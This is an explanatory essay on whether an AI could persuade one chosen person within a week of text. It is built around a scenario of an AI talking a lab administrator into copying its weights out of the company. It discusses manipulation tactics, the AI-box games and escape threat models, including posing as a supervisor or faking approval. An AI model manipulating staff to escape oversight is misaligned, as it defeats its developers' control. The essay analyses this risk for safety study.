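# Can an AI reliably persuade one particular person in a week of text conversation, and how much does that depend on the person?

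## The question, and why one person can matter

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what people believe or do. Most research on it is about chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write replies from large amounts of text, and most of that research measures effects on groups. A narrower and much more disputed claim is that an AI could, through written conversation alone and within about a week, lead a particular person to adopt a new outlook or do something with serious consequences.

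Suppose an administrator at a company that trains AI models has access to the servers that hold a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of those files and enough computers could run the model elsewhere. For seven days, an AI exchanges messages with her and tries to persuade her to copy the files to a machine outside the company. Whether the AI can reliably persuade her, its target, depends on five things: who the target is, what the AI asks of her, how capable the AI is, what it may use besides words, and what rate of success counts as reliable.

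### Five things to fix

People differ in susceptibility, or how likely a given attempt at persuasion is to move them. Some of the difference may come from temperament, meaning lasting dispositions such as agreeableness or a taste for effortful thinking. Some may come from what is happening that week. An administrator who has just lost a promotion may be easier or harder to persuade than she was a month earlier. It also matters how the AI came to be talking to her. Persuading this particular administrator is harder than persuading at least one administrator out of many, and an argument can easily confuse the two.

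The AI's request can be anything from agreeing that the company's access rules are too strict to copying the weights. A forum essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, places the limit of persuasion somewhere between these extremes. (A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended.) It claims that a powerful AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning against a trusted adviser on false evidence, but not to accept that 1+1=3. Two people who disagree about whether an AI could "persuade anyone" may have different requests in mind.

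It is hard to specify how capable the AI must be. The strong claim is usually about later, better models than those tested in published experiments, so a current model's failure does not refute it. But the claim that a "capable enough" AI could persuade someone is empty if "capable enough" just means able to persuade them. Some authors use the term "superpersuasion" for persuasive ability well beyond that of the most persuasive humans, but they set different thresholds for it.

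The same essay imagines a busy politician whose AI tries to convince him that his longtime adviser is undermining him. The AI tells him so, but that is only one of the means of persuasion. His chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often absent. A think-tank report that the AI fabricated makes the adviser's record look poor. He receives emails from constituents, some of them synthetic, pressing the point that the adviser told him to ignore. When he asks for the other side, the AI picks the weakest counterarguments. He also remembers that he once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and that his state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Without the staff, the report, the emails and the past record, his situation would be much closer to that of the administrator, who is only reading text from an AI and can close it. Bribes and threats are a borderline case,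 because the AI can write them in a chat but they have little force without real money or a real secret behind them.

Finally, reliable persuasion means succeeding with high probability, say nine times in ten, on a target named in advance. One week with one administrator produces a single yes or no, which isn't enough to estimate a rate. That takes many targets, all chosen beforehand, with every refusal counted. If the true rate were exactly nine in ten, 29 successes in a row would happen a little less than once in twenty tries (0.9 to the power 29 is about 0.047). So a tester who wanted to rule out a lower rate at the usual 5% level would need about 29 targets and no refusals, which is far more evidence than a few striking successes.

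### Opinions, acts and averages

An outlook change is a change in what a person believes or favours. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating before and after a conversation. A consequential act is something the target does that has real consequences, rather than just saying she agrees. Either can happen without the other. The administrator might become fully convinced that the weights should be public and still not copy them, out of fear or loyalty. She might also copy them without changing her views, because she thought the request was for a routine backup.

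Some researchers now build this separation into their designs. In a study of manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to no AI, explicit AI steering or non-explicit AI steering. Afterwards it measured their attitudes again and, separately, their behaviour. It also distinguished efficacy, roughly whether manipulation works, from propensity, roughly how readily a model attempts it.

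Studies of this kind generally report an average effect, which is the difference in mean outcome between people who had the persuasive conversation and a comparison group who did not. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, by the Oxford researcher Simon (2026), describes an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 British participants discussed political issues with 19 language models. Their views moved by an average of around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That average could mean that every participant moved by 10 points, or that one in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move at all. The difference matters a great deal to somebody worried about the administrator, but it cannot be determined from the mean alone.

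Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. An AI would be persuading the administrator if it argued with her about whether powerful models should belong to everyone, and manipulating her if it posed as her supervisor. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an AI can mislead with true statements by dwelling on the evidence for one side and leaving out the rest. Persuasion and manipulation both count as success for the question about the administrator, since the files get out either way. But an experiment that limited its AI to honest argument may understate what a deceptive one could do.

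A week is an arbitrary test length, between the roughly two hours of an AI-box game and a relationship that lasts for months. In an AI-box game, one person plays an AI and tries by text to get another to release it. Compared with two hours, a week gives the AI time to learn what the target cares about and to try again after a refusal. It also gives the target time to sleep on the matter and mention it to a colleague. But a week is too short to build the long record of good advice on which the politician's story depends, which unfolds over a month with an adviser he already trusts.

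### One employee and an electorate

Writers on catastrophic risk care about whether an AI can persuade one person largely because an AI has no body and acts through the systems it can reach. If a network has no outside connection, or an action needs a person's approval, someone with access may have to take a step for the AI, such as copying a file, granting a permission or connecting a cable. The step can be small, but it is serious because it may be impossible to undo and because the AI may not need to persuade anyone again.

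Swaying an electorate is a different problem from persuading one particular person, because it doesn't matter which voters change their minds. If an election stands at 50.5% to 49.5% and one voter in a hundred switches from the leader to the rival, the result reverses. The natural measure is therefore the cost per persuaded voter, and voters who don't change their minds only add to that cost. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuasion by language model costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

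Nearly all of this changes with the administrator. A small shift in her opinion doesn't help the AI if she still keeps the files where they are. If she refuses, she may also report the conversation, and the company can then cut the AI off. The task is easier if a dozen colleagues have the same access, because the AI may be able to try them in turn, but if only she has it, the AI has to persuade her.

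Researchers cannot ethically test whether an AI can persuade someone to commit the gravest acts. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that even a low success rate on the most severe, criminal topics can cause serious harm, and that experiments on people raise ethical dilemmas. Its test therefore pairs the model with a simulated user and measures only whether the model tries to persuade. This helps show what a model will attempt, but evidence on whether a real person would give in has to come from milder requests.

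An AI may not need to persuade the administrator if it can break in by itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a model that, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already disclosed that AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to that incident, which includes stronger isolation from the internet and a monitoring system that pages staff for its most serious alarms. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If measures like these close the technical routes, however, stopping an AI will depend more on the judgement of a few employees.

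### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

Several large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they consider most dangerous and the steps they will take when a model reaches them. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) contained something close to the claim about the administrator. It tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and graded each from Low to Critical. "High" persuasion meant the effectiveness of a "country-wide change agent", which is the electorate case. "Critical" meant content that could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against "their natural interest", and OpenAI listed extracting secrets among the dangers. The company promised not to develop a model further if it remained Critical after safeguards. The definition sets a high bar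 for who can be persuaded and what they can be persuaded to do, but it gives no time limit and does not specify how many people make up "almost anyone".

OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked risk category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The company moved to handling persuasion through its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

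OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, when it classified Astra, it still linked to the April 2025 version. The Model Spec, updated in October, lists human agency among its five core values, which includes helping users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. CNA also reports that OpenAI admitted current models do not yet fully reflect the text.

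OpenAI still covers persuasion in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets graded tiers for the other risks it covers but not for this one. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful here than testing beforehand.

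Google moved in the opposite direction. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and a company representative told Axios that its new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where severe harm could reasonably result. The threshold includes behaviour as well as belief, and refers to change "over the course of interactions", which could include a week of conversation. But Google, too, labels the level exploratory, and it classes the risk as misuse, meaning harm by people who use the model rather than by a model acting on its own. It recommends only moderate security for such models, partly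 because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse.

That reasoning fits a propaganda campaign much better than it fits the administrator. In his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz made a related complaint about OpenAI's 2025 decision. He thought the company was worrying about "mundane and reversible" effects, and that the threat would not stay that way. An act like the administrator's seems to pass the last of OpenAI's five criteria, because the company can't recover weights once they have left it, while a drift in public opinion leaves time for correction. Whether the act passes the first criterion, plausibility, depends on how persuasive an AI can become.

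## The view that a capable enough AI could persuade almost anyone

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made one of the boldest claims about how persuasive an AI could become, in an imaginary dialogue. One speaker proposes to keep an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. The other answers that this might work for a machine less clever than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks both faster and better than we do, "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". When the first speaker says he can't see how even such an AI could make him let it out if he didn't want to, just by talking to him, the other replies, "It would make you want to let it out."

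That reply contains most of the claim. The administrator's ability to refuse protects the weights only while she wants to refuse. If an AI could change what she wants, she would copy the files even though she could still say no. Yudkowsky sets no time limit and makes no exception for strong-willed people. A more cautious defender can allow some exceptions and hold only that almost anyone would give in.

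People who expect such an AI disagree about when persuasion would arrive relative to its other abilities. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, an AI that was good only at AI research might use that ability to build its own social skills, in which case persuasion could come late. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected it early. In October 2023 he predicted superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence, and Marginal Revolution's *AI Worship* (2023) called the prediction "clearly true". If he is right, researchers could measure the ability in systems that are not yet far above humans in other ways. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports a study that already found frontier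 AI more persuasive in conversation than expert humans, though outperforming experts on average is far short of controlling what someone thinks.

### No known ceiling

The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that anyone, human or machine, could be better at creating cults than the best cult leaders in history. nostalgebraist thought an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but found it much harder to believe in a "super-Hubbard" who could win over people with no inclination to join a cult. The essayist Scott Alexander disagreed, and a reader quoted their exchange in the comments under Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #92: Behind the Curve* (2024).

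Alexander starts by placing the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that a quantity stops at the most extreme value seen so far. He suggests that Socrates might have supposed nothing could be colder than about 40°F (4°C), since Athens probably never got much colder. There is a lowest possible temperature, but it is far below that of a cold day in Athens, and finding it took careful experiments and theory. Alexander accepts that the best manipulator we know of might happen to mark the limit of persuasion, but he has seen no evidence for this, so he assumes it is false.

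Alexander also denies that Hubbard was the best persuader. He says that Hitler joined a party of 55 members and became dictator of a great country in about ten years, and that Muhammad began by converting his family and friends and ruled Arabia by the time he died. Alexander worries about an AI more persuasive than either of them.

The point about the burden of proof seems right. It gives us reason to expect that an AI could be more persuasive than the best human, but the strong claim also depends on how much more. The imaginary Socrates would have been wrong even if the lowest possible temperature were 35°F. The administrator is in danger only if an AI could be persuasive enough to win her over on this request, given her loyalties.

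The historical cases are even weaker evidence about persuading a person named in advance, because the founder of a movement, like a candidate in an election, can take whichever followers come. Muhammad's own city threw him out, as Alexander mentions, and he returned with an army, so he didn't win it over by words alone. His career and Hitler's both took years. Luck also matters, since many people try to start movements and the most successful will have had good timing as well as skill. Alexander replies that racism and discontent have been common everywhere, while there has been only one Hitler. That suggests unusual talent, but there could also have been only one Hitler because success on that scale needed a rare run of circumstances.

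There is some evidence for a limit. The forum essay *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that our ancestors gained both from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways to control a person. It also cites MKUltra, the CIA's research programme on mind control, which had little success, although the essay adds that the CIA does not seem to have run it especially carefully. Both points are evidence against a quick trick that works on everybody. They are weaker evidence against the view that a capable enough AI could persuade almost anyone, because defences that evolved against human manipulators may not hold against an AI that argues in ways no human does.

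Another essay, *The Power of Intelligence*, observes that people often take for granted that there is "ample headroom" above humans in virtually every domain. It gives some reasons to believe this, but notes that any limit on the most intelligent possible mind would also apply to every lesser mind. For persuasion, the limit may be in the listener. If no possible message would get the administrator to copy the files, a more intelligent writer couldn't do it either.

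Mowshowitz is more specific about where the extra ability would come from. He starts with an AI that imitates the best human persuaders, which must be possible in principle because those people exist. He then adds advantages no human has: limitless time to think between replies, a huge store of knowledge, correct reading of every signal the target gives, and no stupid or emotional mistakes. Before each message, the AI could also test many possible continuations on a simulated listener and send the message that led to the best results, much as a chess program searches through moves. Mowshowitz thinks the result would obviously be a "persuasion monster", though he says he has failed to convince people of this. He thinks the only real question is how far AI has to develop first.

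Each of these advantages would help, but some would help less in the administrator's case. Over text, the AI has fewer signals to read because it can't see her face or hear her voice. Rehearsing the conversation helps only to the extent that the simulated listener responds as she would. Unlike a chess program, which can calculate exactly what each move does to the board, the AI has to guess how she will take a remark about her employer. A small error in predicting her reaction to the first message can make the tenth simulated reply useless.

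### Many persuaders in one

Another argument for the view starts with the salespeople, politicians and cult leaders who can change people's minds in ordinary conversation. None of them can persuade most people, but the argument goes that most people are susceptible to at least one kind of persuader. One person might be persuaded by a warm and flattering stranger, another by a severe moralist, and a third by a patient expert with plenty of evidence. An AI that had learned every persuader's skills could use whichever suited its target. It would therefore succeed with most people without having to be better than the best humans at any of those skills.

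How many people an AI with every persuader's skills could persuade depends on how much the persuaders' audiences overlap. Suppose there are 20 persuaders and each can persuade one person in ten. If a person's responses to them are independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If all 20 succeed with the same gullible tenth of the population, an AI with all their skills could still persuade only 10%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but the argument simply assumes that it is near the upper end.

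Even with little overlap, the AI has to find the approach that works on the administrator. Over a week it might manage three serious attempts before she becomes wary or reports it. If it picks three of the 20 approaches at random, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. To get close to 88%, it would nearly always have to work out from her messages which approach to use. The combination argument therefore holds only if the AI is extremely good at reading people and also has a wide repertoire.

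An AI may also be unable to copy some of a human persuader's influence. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that friends and partners probably affect people's views much more than short contacts with strangers do. An AI can write like a loving husband, but it doesn't share a ten-year marriage with the administrator. Success also depends on what the persuader asks for. Most people have at some point bought a car they didn't need, or joined a church, but this doesn't show that most would commit a serious breach of trust for a skilled enough persuader.

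*Risks from AI persuasion* gives a rough estimate of how much training data a developer could buy to teach an AI these skills. With $100 million, a developer could pay people $20 an hour to chat with a model and say afterwards what they thought, which would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. A model could learn a great deal from that many examples. The essay also notes that what people say straight after a conversation may not be what they believe, let alone what they will do. A model trained this way would therefore mainly learn to get people to say they agree.

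The same essay gives a testable definition of "highly competent persuasion". Researchers would warn a person that the AI may lie and can produce fake videos, then let them talk to its on-screen character for as long as they liked. The AI passes if there is about a 50% chance that the person comes away trusting it above other sources of information and continues to do so for the next few days. The effect doesn't have to be permanent, as long as the person comes back before it wears off. This would be a remarkable ability, but it is well short of the strong claim, because the AI has pictures as well as text, succeeds half the time instead of nine times in ten, and gains trust without getting anyone to do something drastic. Even so, the essay gave only a 15% chance that developers could build such a system at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and called its numbers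 "very made-up".

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky's dialogue ends with the second speaker offering to play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours, and to pay the first speaker $10 if he still hasn't let it out. Yudkowsky played this game against Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and against David McFadzean for $20 that July, and won both times. He later said that he then played three more games, against people who offered thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and that he won the first and lost the other two.

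The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky later wrote a fuller set, which most later players have used or adapted. The person playing the AI may lie and manipulate, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does talking them into accepting a blueprint or an internet connection that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including by refusing to listen to reason or dropping out of character, but must keep talking until the time is up. Both players may reveal only the outcome, unless they agree to say more.

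A player called Tuxedage lost a game as the AI in January 2013 and then tried again. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, he reports winning once as gatekeeper, against an AI player called Fjoelsvider, and once as the AI, against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. A third person read the log of the second game and confirmed that it followed the rules. SoundLogic later decided, "after a fair bit of thought", that releasing the AI had been wrong, and described a phase of wanting to let it out. In late September Tuxedage reported losing his next two games. He also wrote that AI players other than himself and Yudkowsky had won only one of the many games he knew about, and that such wins were "the exception rather than the norm".

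About ten years later, another gatekeeper, Datawitch, described losing in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Datawitch had at first dismissed the challenge from a housemate, Ra, believing it was impossible to lose. They played by text from separate rooms, with no money at stake, and after about four hours Datawitch typed the words that released the AI. Two readers of the post reported winning as gatekeepers. One had played in about 2015 and "won with ease", and the other was looking for a stronger opponent.

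### How much the games can show

Yudkowsky called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He won three of five games, a success rate of 60%, but with so few games the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from about 15% to about 95%. Someone who usually wins nine games in ten would win three or fewer out of five about 8% of the time, and someone who usually wins one in five would win three or more about 6% of the time. Five games are therefore too few to show whether Yudkowsky was a reliable persuader or usually failed.

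He also won both of the low-stakes games but only one of the three high-stakes ones, which is weak evidence that people resist harder when they have something to lose. If the stakes made no difference, three wins in five games would still include both low-stakes games three times in ten.

The low stakes almost certainly make the AI look more persuasive than it would be with more at stake. Every gatekeeper knew that typing the words would not release a real AI. Some may have given in partly because the game had become exhausting, or because they thought a win for the AI would get people to take the danger seriously, as one of Datawitch's readers suspected. Two other readers offered to play gatekeeper and risk $10,000 against $1,000 from anyone who thought they could win as the AI. At those odds, an AI player with more than one chance in eleven of winning would make money on average, but the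 first of the two predicted that nobody would accept. Another reader compared the game to prison, where inmates talk to guards all the time and hardly ever talk their way out. Most of those conversations aren't escape attempts, so they don't provide a success rate, but guards do have something to lose if they let an inmate out.

On the other hand, the lack of real stakes also weakens the AI player, because a promise to cure a disease or a threat to ruin someone's life has little force when both people know it is made up. The administrator might believe that an actual AI could do either, and in that respect the games understate what it could achieve.

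Who agrees to play could bias the result in either direction. Yudkowsky said he accepted only people who wanted to box a real AI and could not imagine being persuaded to release it, which should make them harder to persuade than most people. But they also enjoyed long arguments about hypothetical machines, and a commenter on Tuxedage's post wondered whether such people lose because they take arguments too seriously. SoundLogic wanted to play out of curiosity about what could possibly work, and that curiosity makes it harder to ignore the AI's messages. An administrator with no interest in the subject might just be bored. On balance, the choice of players probably makes the AI's success rate higher than it would be with the general public, though nobody has tested this by recruiting gatekeepers at random.

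Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't check whether a gatekeeper was really persuaded, took a bribe, or agreed to lie about the result. Bribes or lies would inflate the AI's record. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he thought readers who saw the winning argument would say it would never have worked on them, forgetting that the AI player would have tried something else. Datawitch's reason is that the conversation touched on private matters and would have gone differently in front of an audience. This suggests that secrecy also helps the AI during the conversation, since a gatekeeper who expects the public to read the log has a reputation to protect. The administrator would be in a similar position if she knew her company monitored her conversations with the AI.

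Unreported games push the apparent success rate up, possibly by a lot. A gatekeeper who says no for two hours and wins has little to write about, and one of Datawitch's readers admitted to not reporting such a win. Suppose people play 50 games and the AI wins five. If all five wins are written up but only one loss in nine is, the public record will show five wins and five losses, making a true rate of 10% look like 50%. Yudkowsky recommended announcing each game in advance to prevent this, but Datawitch and Ra told only a few friends.

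Several of the rules also make the gatekeeper's position weaker than the administrator's. The gatekeeper can't close the window. A gatekeeper who asks for a week to think it over can be told that the week has passed, and real friends may not give advice. The rules also assume that the gatekeeper has every right to release the AI, so giving in breaks no law or promise to an employer. Tuxedage also banned gatekeepers from replying "k" to everything or browsing other sites during the game, which made it harder to resist by not paying attention. The ban on winning by trickery, however, works against the AI, because a real AI would be just as free if the administrator copied its weights by mistake.

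The games do show fairly well that people can be badly wrong about their own resistance. Datawitch was certain of winning and lost to a housemate described as smart and charismatic, "but not excessively so". If the administrator confidently told her company that an AI could not talk her into copying the weights, that should not reassure the company much.

The largest bias in the other direction is that humans played the AI in every game. Datawitch argues that a real superintelligence would have far more speed, knowledge and time than a human player, so a human win is at least weak evidence that the machine could win too. This seems fair for gatekeepers who lost or came close to losing. For those who were never tempted, the games don't show whether a better opponent would have made any difference, and some people doubt that words alone ever could.

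## The view that words alone cannot do this

The economist Bryan Caplan told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he has "great confidence" that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. Wiblin, who worries about AI much more than Caplan does, agreed at once and moved on to other dangers.

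The claim is easy to agree with because it is so narrow. Ten words fixed in advance can't respond to anything the listener says, and Caplan picked an act that most people would resist more than almost any other. The administrator's AI has seven days, and it could write each message after seeing her answer to the last. If she spent an hour a day reading its messages at 200 words a minute, she would read 84,000 words, about the length of a novel. A conversation does seem to work better than a fixed message. In the British experiment on political issues, it was between 41% and 52% more effective, according to Simon. But an improvement of about half would not make a hopeless request likely to succeed.

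Caplan himself thinks words can have a large effect, given enough time or the right readers. In the same interview he says it is very hard for a psychologically normal person to listen to a biased news source for a long time without picking up its views, even if they know about the bias. He also estimates, from polls on Twitter, that he has talked hundreds of people into having children, mainly through a book on the subject. Wiblin had read the book too, but he gave it only a 10% or 20% chance of having tipped his own decision, which he described as a close call.

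These examples suggest a more defensible version of Caplan's view, in which words can sway undecided people and change others slowly over years, but can't within a week get a settled person to do something she strongly opposes. Sceptics have several arguments for this, and they don't all rule out the same things.

### A narrow channel

Sceptics think an AI confined to text is like a chess program that plays far better than any human but would still lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. However well the AI plans, it can influence the administrator only through the messages it sends her, and it can learn about her only from her replies. Two administrators could write identical messages all week and still differ in what determines whether they would copy the files, so an approach that persuades one could fail with the other.

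The strength of the chess comparison depends on how many pieces are missing. A version of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, trained to start without its queen, beats most human players in fast games. On the usual count, a queen is worth 9 of the 39 points for all the pieces except the king, so this program starts without nearly a quarter of its material. Great skill can make up for some handicaps and presumably not for others. Nobody knows how large a handicap being limited to text is, so the comparison shows only that intelligence might not be enough.

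Some direct evidence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, who compared AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the AIs moved people's views by about 5 points more than the experts did. So text alone allows more persuasion than these experts achieved with it. But Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage to how quickly it supplied large amounts of information. When they limited it to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could tie with it.

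This result supports the sceptics fairly well. The AI seems to have won by delivering more words, and there is little sign that each word was more persuasive. That advantage should shrink over a week, because the administrator can't read any faster, and the fiftieth fact about the benefits of open research will probably persuade her less than the fifth.

### Persuasion as a trade

Sceptics suspect that much of what looks like skill with words is really a trade, in which the words mainly tell the listener what she will get. A car dealer can offer a test drive, and an employer can offer a salary and a title. When a mother asks her son for flowers on Mother's Day, he knows that he will see her again and that she will be hurt if he forgets. An AI that can only write has no money, no standing among the administrator's friends, and no company to offer except the conversation, and she can close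 the laptop if the AI nags her.

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that text can supply much of what people want. It lists romantic love, religious awe, a feeling of intellectual superiority and a sense of adventure, and says that aspects of all of these appear in some deluded users' relationships with their chatbots. The essay acknowledges that these users are probably more mentally ill than average, so they are a poor guide to how the administrator would respond. It predicts that smarter models will affect more typical people too.

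Romance fraud is better evidence, because the fraudsters have nothing to give. They get people to send their savings to a partner who does not exist, often without ever meeting in person. The target only has to believe that she will get something in return. But fraudsters approach many people, most of whom ignore them, and often spend months on the ones who answer.

Another essay, *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, accepts that persuasion is largely a trade but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that the most effective method is to bribe or blackmail someone, who then needn't believe the request is a good one. It expects AI to become vastly better than humans at this, because an AI could find out everyone's secrets, fears and desires. But the sceptics' claim is about words alone, so it doesn't cover an AI that can dig up the administrator's secrets and act on them.

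The one thing of value that an AI can honestly deliver in text is work. In a week it could fix the administrator's code, explain her father's diagnosis and rewrite her application for a better job. She might feel she owed it something, but how much would depend on whether she could get the same help elsewhere, since a favour that any other chatbot would do for free creates little obligation. The trade argument looks strong against an ordinary chatbot and weaker against an AI that alone could find a treatment for her father.

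### Audiences that were ready to follow

Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian peasant with a reputation as a healer, gained great influence over the last tsar of Russia and his wife. He is a more useful example than the founder of a mass movement, because his power depended on two particular people. But they were unusually open to him, because their son had haemophilia and they believed Rasputin could heal the boy. The tsarina was also foreign-born and isolated at court. Others at court had no such need of him, and in 1916 a group of nobles and their allies murdered him.

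Sceptics explain other famous persuaders in much the same way. Carl Jung thought of Hitler as a mouthpiece for what was already in his followers' minds. Colleagues of Steve Jobs joked about his "reality distortion field", but its large effects were mostly confined to selling computers and phones. If such people had a general power to persuade, some of them should have succeeded repeatedly in very different settings, and clear cases are hard to find. Lyndon Johnson may be one, since Robert Caro's biography describes him winning over fellow politicians one at a time for decades. But as Senate majority leader, Johnson had committee seats and other favours to hand out, so some of his success probably came from trading favours for support.

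The best reply is that an AI could look for the right circumstances. Over a week of conversation, it might learn that the administrator has a sick child, or that she thinks the company cheated her out of a promotion, and build its request around that. This only works if such circumstances already exist. The AI can't give her a grievance as deep as one that took years to form, although it might make a small one feel larger.

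Hypnosis is the closest thing to control by words that most people can think of. Sceptics say that it works only on willing and suggestible people, and that even then a hypnotist can't make them harm themselves or others. The research supports the point about suggestibility quite well. Psychologists measure it by giving people a standard series of suggestions, such as that an outstretched arm is becoming too heavy to hold up, and counting how many take effect. Most people respond to some of them, and roughly one in ten responds to nearly all. The scores are fairly stable. Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo (1989) retested 50 people after 25 years and found a correlation of 0.71 between the two sets of scores. Someone with a low score may feel very little even if she is willing, and a more skilful hypnotist can't do much to change that.

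It is less clear whether hypnosis can make people do harmful things. In 1965 Martin Orne and Frederick Evans asked six hypnotised people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their bare fingers and throw acid at an assistant. The experimenters had secretly made the tasks safe. Five of the six obeyed, but so did all six people in a second group who were only pretending to be hypnotised. Participants said afterwards that they had felt sure the experimenters would keep everyone safe.

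Hypnosis doesn't seem to have given the experimenters any special control, which supports the sceptics. But the experiment also suggests that ordinary people will do alarming things without hypnosis if they trust whoever is in charge. Rather than attempt anything like a trance, an AI that wanted the files would probably do better to convince the administrator that her company had approved the copy, a form of manipulation that needs only words.

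### Five levels of persuasive ability

In April 2026 one sceptic drew up a scale that makes it easier to see how much each of these arguments denies.

| Level | What an AI at this level could do |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Convince people of a well-supported idea that it is explaining, but do worse than a friend or a fairly good salesperson in general |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match someone in the target's life who badly wants something, or the best salesperson at a local car dealer |
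| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, and get people to devote their lives to a new cause |
| 4. Hypnotic | Go well beyond those people, either by fitting their kind of appeal to each member of a very large audience (4a) or by getting individuals to do some things they would never normally do, through means that seem incomprehensible (4b) |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make a person do anything their body is capable of |

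If persuasion is mostly trade, an AI with only text may get stuck around level 2, because it lacks what even a mediocre car dealer has, which is something to trade. The argument from circumstances puts the limit at about level 3, and casts doubt on whether level 3 is a skill anyone could use on a chosen target. The evidence from hypnosis counts mainly against level 4b, and the narrowness of text as a channel counts mainly against level 5. Caplan's ten words rule out only something close to level 5. The scale's author would be surprised by anything above level 4a, and so accepts the possibility of a machine that many other sceptics would consider impossible.

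Most of what level 4a adds to level 3 is numbers, which don't help with a single administrator. Fitting the appeal to her might help, but the early evidence for that is weak. Simon reports that in the British experiment, models that packed more facts into their answers were more persuasive, while adapting the answers to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference. But the AI would learn far more about her in a week of conversation than her age and politics, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a tailored appeal would work on her.

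Level 5 is very unlikely through text. The argument that it's possible is that if a person can perform an action, there must be some brain state in which she would perform it, and perhaps some sequence of words would produce that state. AI models do have this weakness. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can calculate an innocent-looking input that triggers an output of their choice. But nobody has a comparable copy of the administrator's brain. An attacker can also run a model thousands of times from the same starting point, whereas the administrator remembers every failed attempt. The strong claim doesn't depend on level 5, however, because a person might copy files for ordinary reasons.

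The scale also treats persuasion as a single ability. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses similar tiers, from the median human up to "genuinely superhuman", but ties the middle ones to particular tasks. For example, peak human ability means Henry Kissinger at diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussions. On this approach, an AI could reach peak human ability at debating policy with strangers long before it could talk a wary professional into breaking a rule.

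### From experiments to the world outside

Simon is more moderate. He accepts that AI can change people's minds, but doubts that this will matter as much as some people fear. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is harder, he thinks, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He makes even the British result look modest, comparing the average change to going into a bar mildly opposed to beer and coming out lukewarm about it, but still preferring white wine.

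Experimenters avoid the attention problem by paying people to talk to a chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran that experiment, acknowledges that this limits what its results show. The most effective persuasion happened in long conversations full of information, and it is unclear how much people would voluntarily take part in these outside a survey.

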